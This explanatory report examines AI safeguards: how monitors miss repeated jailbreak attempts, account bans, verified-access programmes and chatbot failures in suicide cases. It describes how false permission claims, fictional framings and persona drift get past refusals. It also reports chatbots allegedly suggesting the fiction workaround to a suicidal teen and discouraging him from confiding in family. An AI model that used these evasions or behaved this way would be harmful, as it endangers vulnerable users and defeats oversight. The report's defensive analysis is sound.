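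The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the attempts in one search resemble each other. A monitor that misses a disguise once will probably miss it again. Suppose it flags half of all disguises 60% of the time and never flags the other half. The average detection rate is still 30%, but an attacker who keeps to one disguise has about a 50% chance of making 20 attempts unnoticed, compared with 0.08% if attempts were independent. The chance is 51% for four attempts, so the extra 16 add almost no risk of being flagged.

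Dependence can also help the provider, for example if the first flag leads to closer checks on all the account's later messages. Either way, a detection rate for single messages is a poor guide to how often a provider will notice a whole search.

### From a flag to a ban

Providers often start with a warning. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* advises users to avoid prompts that may lead to disallowed content and to check that only authorised people use the account. Anyone who thinks the warning is a mistake can appeal through a link in the warning email.

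According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, or for being created in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. For developers who build on those models, warnings depend on violations across the developer's whole account, so a handful of customers trying to extract the sauce recipe could earn the restaurant's software company a warning. This gives the software company a practical reason to pass on the scrambled user IDs that Anthropic recommends.

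TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that Anthropic "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak its model, so users can lose access even if their attempts fail.

Human reviewers who investigate a blocked request can uncover account abuse that the filter alone would not reveal. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, and study how it spreads and evades immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because of the subject and a link to a military research institute. Its investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

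Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic. The operator had to spend time and effort to regain access, but did so within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a study of attempts to copy a model, found that monitors that check each account separately can miss activity spread over many accounts. It also found that ordinary users with a shared task can look like a coordinated campaign.

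### Why a typed claim is not authorization

Many of the attackers in the Talos logs simply said they had permission. Anthropic found a similar false claim when it investigated a user who wanted documents for an anti-torpedo weapon. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic concluded that they were connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer.

A user's claim in a chat to have permission shouldn't count as authorization. It comes from the person whose permission is in question, and the model usually has nothing to check it against. Anyone can make the same claim, and a user whose first version fails can try another. A more detailed story may be more persuasive without being better evidence. A claim can still be useful context when little harm would follow if it were false, so an assistant has no reason to verify a customer's statement that she is cooking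 for twelve.

A check outside the model relies on something the user can't change by typing. The restaurant could give its managers separate accounts and have the software fetch the secret recipe only for those accounts. A customer who claimed to be the owner, or asked the assistant to play one, would not get the recipe because it would not be in the text the model reads.

Providers can't restrict access to dangerous knowledge quite as neatly, since a general model has already learned much of it in training, but they can change which safeguards apply to a verified account. Anthropic does this with its latest models. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while only vetted users can get Mythos for advanced security and biology work.

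OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work separates approval from conversation even more clearly. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization, planned work and identity. After approval, an organization's administrator chooses which staff or projects get access. The model refuses less only when someone turns on a setting for the request. In OpenAI's coding app, that setting is a switch outside the chat, off by default. Even with the setting on, users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

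### What verified users have to prove

Anthropic has a similar programme with three levels, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on an organization's own systems | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
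| Specialized | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations applying for the Red Team level need evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These checks provide better evidence of permission than any chat message could, but Anthropic still relies on the organization's word about individual tests.

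Approval doesn't remove every restriction. At all three levels, Anthropic prohibits extortion, attacks meant to knock services offline, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. At the Specialized level, it reviews every applicant in collaboration with the US government.

OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should scale with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Its current rules follow this principle fairly closely. Daybreak's lower tier, Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless an organization has approval for the higher tier, Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

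A verified account is also worth stealing, because anyone who stole a key with reduced safeguards would get more help from the model, and their requests would appear to come from a trusted customer. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who took an AI access key from one company and used it for about three weeks to attack others. To limit this risk, Anthropic requires Defense users to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting such keys from them on December 15, 2026. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1, 2026, individuals in OpenAI's security programme have had to sign in with a passkey tied to a physical device. Those who don't get only standard access to ChatGPT.

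### Why biology is harder

In security work, a provider can at least ask who owns the system, but biology has no equivalent test because the same experiment can help someone develop a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

Two researchers in Anthropic's threat report were redesigning toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so the classifier let most of this work proceed, as intended. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't allow the benefits of such research while preventing the harms, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities.

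The alternative is to restrict everyone. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, because the product routed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also says that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

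Organizations can apply for special access to avoid those restrictions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organization must name someone to oversee access and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund and treats false information on the application as a breach of contract. A model can't impose these consequences on someone who lies to it in a chat.

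These checks establish who someone is much better than what they intend to do. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and some might have passed an identity check. Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant any harm. Anthropic therefore considers more than identity in its security programme. An earlier October 2026 version of its rules listed the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert or compel access, and whether the work mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, its Japanese application page for security access.

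Governments can impose much blunter rules on who may use a model. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on security grounds. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. Such a rule excludes foreign researchers doing legitimate work and doesn't prevent misuse by US citizens.

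### Privacy

A provider has to keep some record of earlier conversations to recognise a series of jailbreak attempts. These records may contain a user's medical worries or a company's unreleased plans, and verified access adds passports and photographs to the data collected. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and its security programme requires human review of automated flags.

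Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. Attackers can exploit this protection too. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

As a compromise, Anthropic proposes running automated monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own systems, so a hospital or bank could keep control of its records without giving up monitoring. The system isn't available yet, and in the meantime eligible security customers who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement. OpenAI handles access and data retention separately, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention.

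Neither arrangement helps someone with an ordinary consumer account much, because they have no infrastructure of their own to store the records. Their privacy depends on how much the provider keeps, for how long, and who can read it. A provider could reduce the intrusion by storing a count of flagged messages instead of every conversation, but a reviewer would then have less evidence for correcting a mistake.

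### Mistaken suspensions

Appeals are the main remedy for a wrongful ban. The table combines the latest half-yearly figures from Anthropic (2026) with those it published in February and August 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
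| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

The low success rate doesn't show that the other bans were correct. Anthropic reviews its own decisions, and appeals in each period equaled at most about 5% of bans. Many banned accounts may belong to spammers who never expected to keep them, but some legitimate users may have given up. The totals also include bans for other reasons, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, so they can't show how many people Anthropic banned for jailbreaking or how often it was wrong about them.

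Anthropic can pause an entire organization because of unusual activity, so a mistake can affect members whose own accounts are in good standing. These members can request a review, and banned users can still export at least some of their data. According to Anthropic's appeals page, however, replies are taking longer than normal.

Verification can introduce errors of its own. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user complained that OpenAI had rejected their application even though Persona, an identity-checking service, had confirmed who they were. Support staff reportedly said they could not find the cause or escalate the case. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but an appeal is of little use if nobody handling it can change the decision.

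A provider can limit the damage by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. After a few flags, it could slow the account down or apply stricter safeguards for a day, and suspend the account only after a person has read the requests. This would help users flagged by mistake, such as the cook with the tomato sauce, but a patient attacker can use the delay to finish the attack.

### Models that no provider watches

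Account controls don't apply when someone downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs the model on their own computer. A person banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore switch to an open model, as one attacker in the Talos logs did.

Anthropic's threat report describes several similar cases. One military researcher in China ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and the rocket group in Yemen had built simulation tools that no longer depended on Claude. The operator of the biology platform changed its software to send sensitive prompts to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

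Account controls still limit who can use the strongest models. Because of the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models, a researcher planning risky bird flu experiments worked only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that they gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have provided. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but the estimate is plausible given the two models' limited ability in biology.

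This protection lasts only while models outside the provider's control are worse at the task. An old open model may be good enough for a harmful but simple request, such as writing a hateful speech. In that case, account controls only prevent the provider's own product from producing the content, which still matters to the provider and its customers.

A business that builds on an open-weight model can still monitor its own product. If the restaurant's software company builds the cooking assistant on such a model, it can require accounts, limit messages and review flags. But the company that made the model no longer provides a second check.

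### From a jailbreak to a fix

A bug bounty pays people to report the jailbreaks they find. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). It ran the programme with HackerOne, which manages such rewards, and gave participants early access to the filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

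TIME reported that a researcher had by then found one universal jailbreak through the programme and received $25,000, and that Anthropic had patched it. The programme is intended to work this way, with an outsider reporting the method privately, the company confirming that it works, and engineers fixing the vulnerability before many others learn of it.

Testing a system and attacking it produce very similar logs, so a researcher who sends hundreds of jailbreak attempts from an ordinary account risks the same suspension as an attacker. Writing "this is a safety test" in each prompt shouldn't help. A bounty programme can solve this as verified access does, by registering testers outside the chat and telling them what they may try.

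The company then has to choose a fix that covers more than the reported wording without blocking harmless requests. Anthropic has prepared several rapid responses with different trade-offs. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for unreported jailbreaks.

Bounties pay for the discoveries a company cares about most. Anthropic's 2025 offer covered universal jailbreaks related to weapons, so it would have paid nothing for a persona that produced racist speeches. Other problems need a different channel, and the index of help pages in Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists public vulnerability reporting separately from the model safety bounty. The restaurant's software company could start with something simpler, such as an email address for reports and a promise not to ban people who use it in good faith.

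## When the user is the person at risk

Some safeguards protect the user. Suppose a customer tells the cooking assistant that she has a severe peanut allergy, and forty messages later asks how to make satay sauce. A good assistant would remember the allergy and suggest a version without peanuts. The customer may assume the assistant has taken her allergy into account, and she isn't trying to steal a recipe or break a rule.

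The most serious cases involve suicide and self-harm. In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 to reach a trained counsellor. People elsewhere can contact a local crisis line or emergency number.

### Two threat models

A threat model describes who might cause harm and what a safeguard has to prevent. Jailbreak research mostly assumes an adversary who wants help harming other people, expects a refusal and tries to get around it. The safeguard succeeds if this person gets no useful help.

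A child or an adult in distress needs a different kind of protection. They can get past a safeguard without any expertise, simply by explaining more, changing the subject or asking again, as people ordinarily do in conversation, and they may not know the safeguard was there. Leaving with nothing useful is a poor outcome for them, and suspending their account could cut them off when they need help.

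An answer can also harm this user without containing any forbidden information. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his mother. A usefulness score such as StrongREJECT was not built to detect this kind of harm.

Jailbreak benchmarks consist mostly of isolated requests, so they provide little evidence about these users. Safeguards against self-harm requests looked strong in the 2023 persona study, at 16%, and in Larsen's repeated tests, but both tested each question on its own. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician who helped study chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that the chatbots mostly just referred people to a hotline. His team did not test the back-and-forth conversations common among young people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

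### Six chatbots and a stated intention

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs in Suicide and Self-Harm Contexts*, held two scripted conversations with each of six chatbots, one about self-harm and one about suicide. Each conversation opened with the user disclosing an intention to harm themselves, and the researchers continued it to test whether the safeguards stayed in place. They stopped once a chatbot consistently declined, and had a practising doctor check whether the information in the answers could lead to lethal harm. Schoene and Canca knew of no earlier jailbreak study set in mental health.

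| Chatbot | Self-harm conversation | Suicide conversation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, paid | Failed | Failed |
| Perplexity AI | Failed | Failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failed | Held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Failed | Held |
| ChatGPT-4o, free | Held | Held |
| Pi AI | Held | Held |

The opening disclosure triggered the safeguards, and the chatbots directed the user to sources of help. Some safeguards then failed after as few as two turns, although the user never withdrew the stated intention.

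"Failed" covers a wide range of answers. Claude was marked as failing the self-harm conversation even though it gave only general information, while Perplexity and the paid version of ChatGPT gave detailed answers in both conversations. Schoene and Canca write in their introduction that five chatbots gave the user enough information in at least one conversation, but they mark only four in their results. They also report one outcome per conversation, so chance could explain why the paid version of ChatGPT failed and the free version did not. Providers have since replaced most of these models.

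Schoene and Canca argue that disclosing an imminent, high-risk intention should always switch on strong protection, and ask what, if anything, should be able to switch it off. A company could record the disclosure outside the chat model, so that a stricter filter stays on no matter what the user types next. The control would then depend on recognising one disclosure rather than the danger in every later message. But the company would still need a way to lift the restriction for someone who has recovered or whose message it misread.

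### What the Raine family and OpenAI claim

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Their law firm, Edelson PC, detailed the allegations in the *First Amended Complaint*.

The family alleges that ChatGPT first raised the possibility that Adam was asking for fiction. In one later exchange, they say, it resisted a question and offered crisis resources, then answered once he gave a fictional purpose. They argue that he had learned from the product how to get around its safeguards. If this account is right, the exchange meets the definition of a jailbreak, since the model answered a question it had just declined, but ChatGPT had suggested the fictional purpose to a boy who had repeatedly told it he was suicidal.

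The family also alleges that OpenAI had ample warning. According to the complaint, the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. But a photograph from his last day, which the family considers an unmistakable warning, received a self-harm score of zero.

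OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows it did not cause his death. It added that he had described significant risk factors going back several years before he used ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal to provide context. OpenAI later added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

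The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was also blaming Adam for breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). The dispute depends on which threat model applies. Blaming Adam for breaking the terms means treating him as an adversary, while his family sees him as the person the safeguards were meant to protect.

The factual claims are easier to reconcile, because a chatbot can refer someone to help a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. Suicide usually has several causes, so we can't tell from the number of referrals or flags whether ChatGPT contributed.

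No court has yet decided that question. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the pretrial steps the cases share. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

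By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

### When the character is the product

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test made up of single prompts, but 73.5% on one with several rounds of conversation. The tests may have differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due to length alone. Still, the results show that a model can score perfectly on single prompts and fail often in the kind of conversation people actually have.

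Conversation length matters partly because months of warm, confiding exchanges make another warm, confiding reply more likely. Memory extends this influence across conversations. The Raine complaint describes a memory feature, on by default, that saved personal details and used them to shape later answers. It also describes human-like expressions of empathy. Each feature has an ordinary use, but together they can create the persona of a close friend who always understands, even though nobody wrote a prompt for it. A model in that role may be less likely to interrupt the conversation with safety guidance.

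In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that emotionally vulnerable users tended to draw models away from their default assistant role, while coding and writing tasks kept them close to it. They also linked departures from that role to harmful answers, so a user could weaken a model's refusals just by confiding in it.

Another of the coordinated cases alleges this kind of drift. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawsuit says that after he mentioned a book about a Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas unprompted. If so, ChatGPT adopted the persona without being asked.

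Companion apps go further and make the persona the product. Character.AI lets users create characters and hold open-ended conversations with them. The description that keeps a character consistent works technically like the personas in jailbreak tests, although the app's developers don't intend it to defeat refusals. When a user needs help from a real person, a model playing a devoted partner has to choose between staying in character and stepping out of it to say so. Persona modulation exploits the same conflict of objectives.

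In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, in Florida. She alleged that its characters presented themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. In May 2025, the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's free speech argument at that stage. The judge also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design contributed to the death.

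Character.AI had already added a separate model for teenagers and tools for parents when it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, starting with a limit of two hours a day. The company was under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, so the decision doesn't prove that its filters had failed. But it replaces a safeguard that depends on assessing each conversation with one that depends only on knowing the user's age.

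### Estimating and checking age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. It uses signals such as the account's age, the hours when someone is active and their stated age, so it doesn't depend on the wording of any one message. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the settings for teenagers. An adult given these settings by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

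Knowing a user's age helps only if the product acts on it. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. In August 2025, before age prediction existed, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT. They posed as 13-year-olds, asked about self-harm, drugs and eating disorders, and classed more than half of its 1,200 answers as harmful. The group set its own standard for harm, but the test suggests that a stated age made too little difference.

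Age estimates will often be wrong for users close to 18. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-based age estimation in 2024, even good systems were off by about three years on average, too much to reliably separate a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Suppose a large service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its predictor identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly labels 5% of the adults as minors. It would miss 10,000 minors and restrict 45,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone it restricted.

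A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult has no reason to correct the error, so it tends to last. An adult mistaken for a minor does have a reason, though correcting the error means giving up some privacy. An identity check is more accurate, but a child can still use an older person's verified account.

### Parental controls and limits on role-play

After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent can set quiet hours or turn off memory, and neither setting depends on what the teenager types. Turning off memory also removes one of the features that can help a long relationship with the chatbot develop.

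The weak point is that a parent has to act first. The parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and the teenager can open another account or use ChatGPT without logging in. Families who see no danger have little reason to set up the controls. Mathias Habib's father told reporters that the family had felt his son was "totally safe". The news report doesn't say whether they had set up any controls, but they would have been unlikely to use a safeguard that depends on a parent being worried. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also disputes how OpenAI describes its protections, and opens by contradicting a statement it attributes to the company's page on parental controls.

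The stricter way to limit role-play for minors is to ban open-ended chat, as Character.AI does. The ban doesn't depend on wording, because it removes the conversation in which a persona could develop. OpenAI instead restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play for users it believes are under 18. Teenagers can still rehearse a job interview, but the system has to recognise the forbidden kinds of role-play from the text, so rewording and gradual change can defeat it. With a ban, a teenager can move to an app with weaker safeguards. Losing a character may also distress someone who has come to rely on it, which is a good reason to reduce access gradually.

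### Crisis referrals and alerts

A crisis referral usually depends on the user's wording, because the system has to recognise signs of distress before it can suggest help. A permanent help button would avoid this problem, but the user would have to choose to press it.

Models have become better at recognizing users at risk. In October 2025, OpenAI tested models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and judged 91% of an updated GPT-5's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who reviewed such answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard for an acceptable answer is uncertain.

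Raine is the clearest warning against relying on referrals alone. OpenAI presents more than 100 of them as evidence that ChatGPT behaved responsibly, but they also show how often a referral can appear without changing the course of a conversation. A referral also has to suit the person receiving it. In an example from *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024), Llama 2 70B properly declined a request and then named two crisis services, but both were American, so someone in Lebanon would have needed a different list.

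An alert to another person doesn't rely on the user to seek help. OpenAI's parental controls can alert parents that a teenager may be in acute distress, after the system flags the case and trained staff review it. In August 2025, the company said it was also exploring a way for people to name a trusted emergency contact in advance.

Alerts still start with a detector that reads messages, but they can use evidence from a whole account, so the wording of any one message matters less. If the complaint's figures are right, a rule that ignored every flag below 90% confidence would still have left 23 warnings about Adam to act on, which suggests that the lack of a response was a bigger problem than detection.

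The number of people at risk makes it hard to respond. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, far more than a small team could review. Alerts can also go to the wrong person, which might harm a teenager who is unsafe at home. Teenagers who expect an alert might stop confiding in anything that could send one. Offering a choice of contacts would reduce this danger.

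### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may cover general assistants as well as apps like Character.AI. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, which would probably include the restaurant's cooking assistant.

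For all users, the operator must:

- disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a person, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

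The law requires a protocol, but not one that works in a long conversation. Its extra duties towards minors also depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives a company little reason to find out. Another California law, AB 1043, should narrow that gap. As passed in 2025, it requires operating systems, from January 2027, to ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age range to apps. A developer who receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. But the age is self-declared, so a child with a parent's device may still appear to be an adult.

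New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for signs of suicidal intent. It extends the three-hourly reminder to adults. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

State governments are also using older laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it mainly of claiming without basis that its products were safe. The complaints cite easily circumvented guardrails, the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, and inadequate checks on whether users are children. If the lawsuits succeed, a company could be liable for overstating a weak safeguard even where no law required a better one.

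### Fiction, frank advice and ending the conversation

Adults have good reasons to discuss suicide with a chat model. A novelist may be writing about a bereaved family, and a nurse or a worried friend may need frank information about warning signs. Blocking the whole subject would fail all of them, and an adult wrongly labelled as a teenager would lose access to much else. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on companion chatbots for children, objecting that its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

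Restricting what answers contain does less damage than banning whole subjects. Guidelines for reporting on suicide, for example, allow journalists to describe grief, warning signs and recovery, but advise them to leave out the method. A novelist loses little under the same rule, because a scene can convey despair without being usable as instructions. An output filter can apply the rule whatever story surrounds the request. The threshold for blocking an answer should be lower when a user has disclosed an intention to harm themselves, even if this occasionally inconveniences a writer.

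The harder objection is that a block may end the conversation at the worst moment. Someone who receives a stock refusal may conclude that nobody wants to listen, or turn to a model with no safeguards. The Raine complaint, however, objects to the opposite policy. It alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced outright refusals with instructions to make users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation", and that ChatGPT therefore kept talking with Adam when it should have stopped.

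A model can keep refusing to give dangerous information while continuing to talk to the person at risk. It can acknowledge what they have said, ask whether they are safe and encourage them to contact someone they trust. Schoene and Canca note that distraction and delay can help when an impulse is strong, which is a reason not to end the conversation abruptly, as well as a reason not to comply. However, a sympathetic chatbot can also become a substitute for human help. Clinicians can intervene in person, even against a patient's wishes in an emergency, but a chatbot can only keep talking unless the company has connected it to someone who can act.
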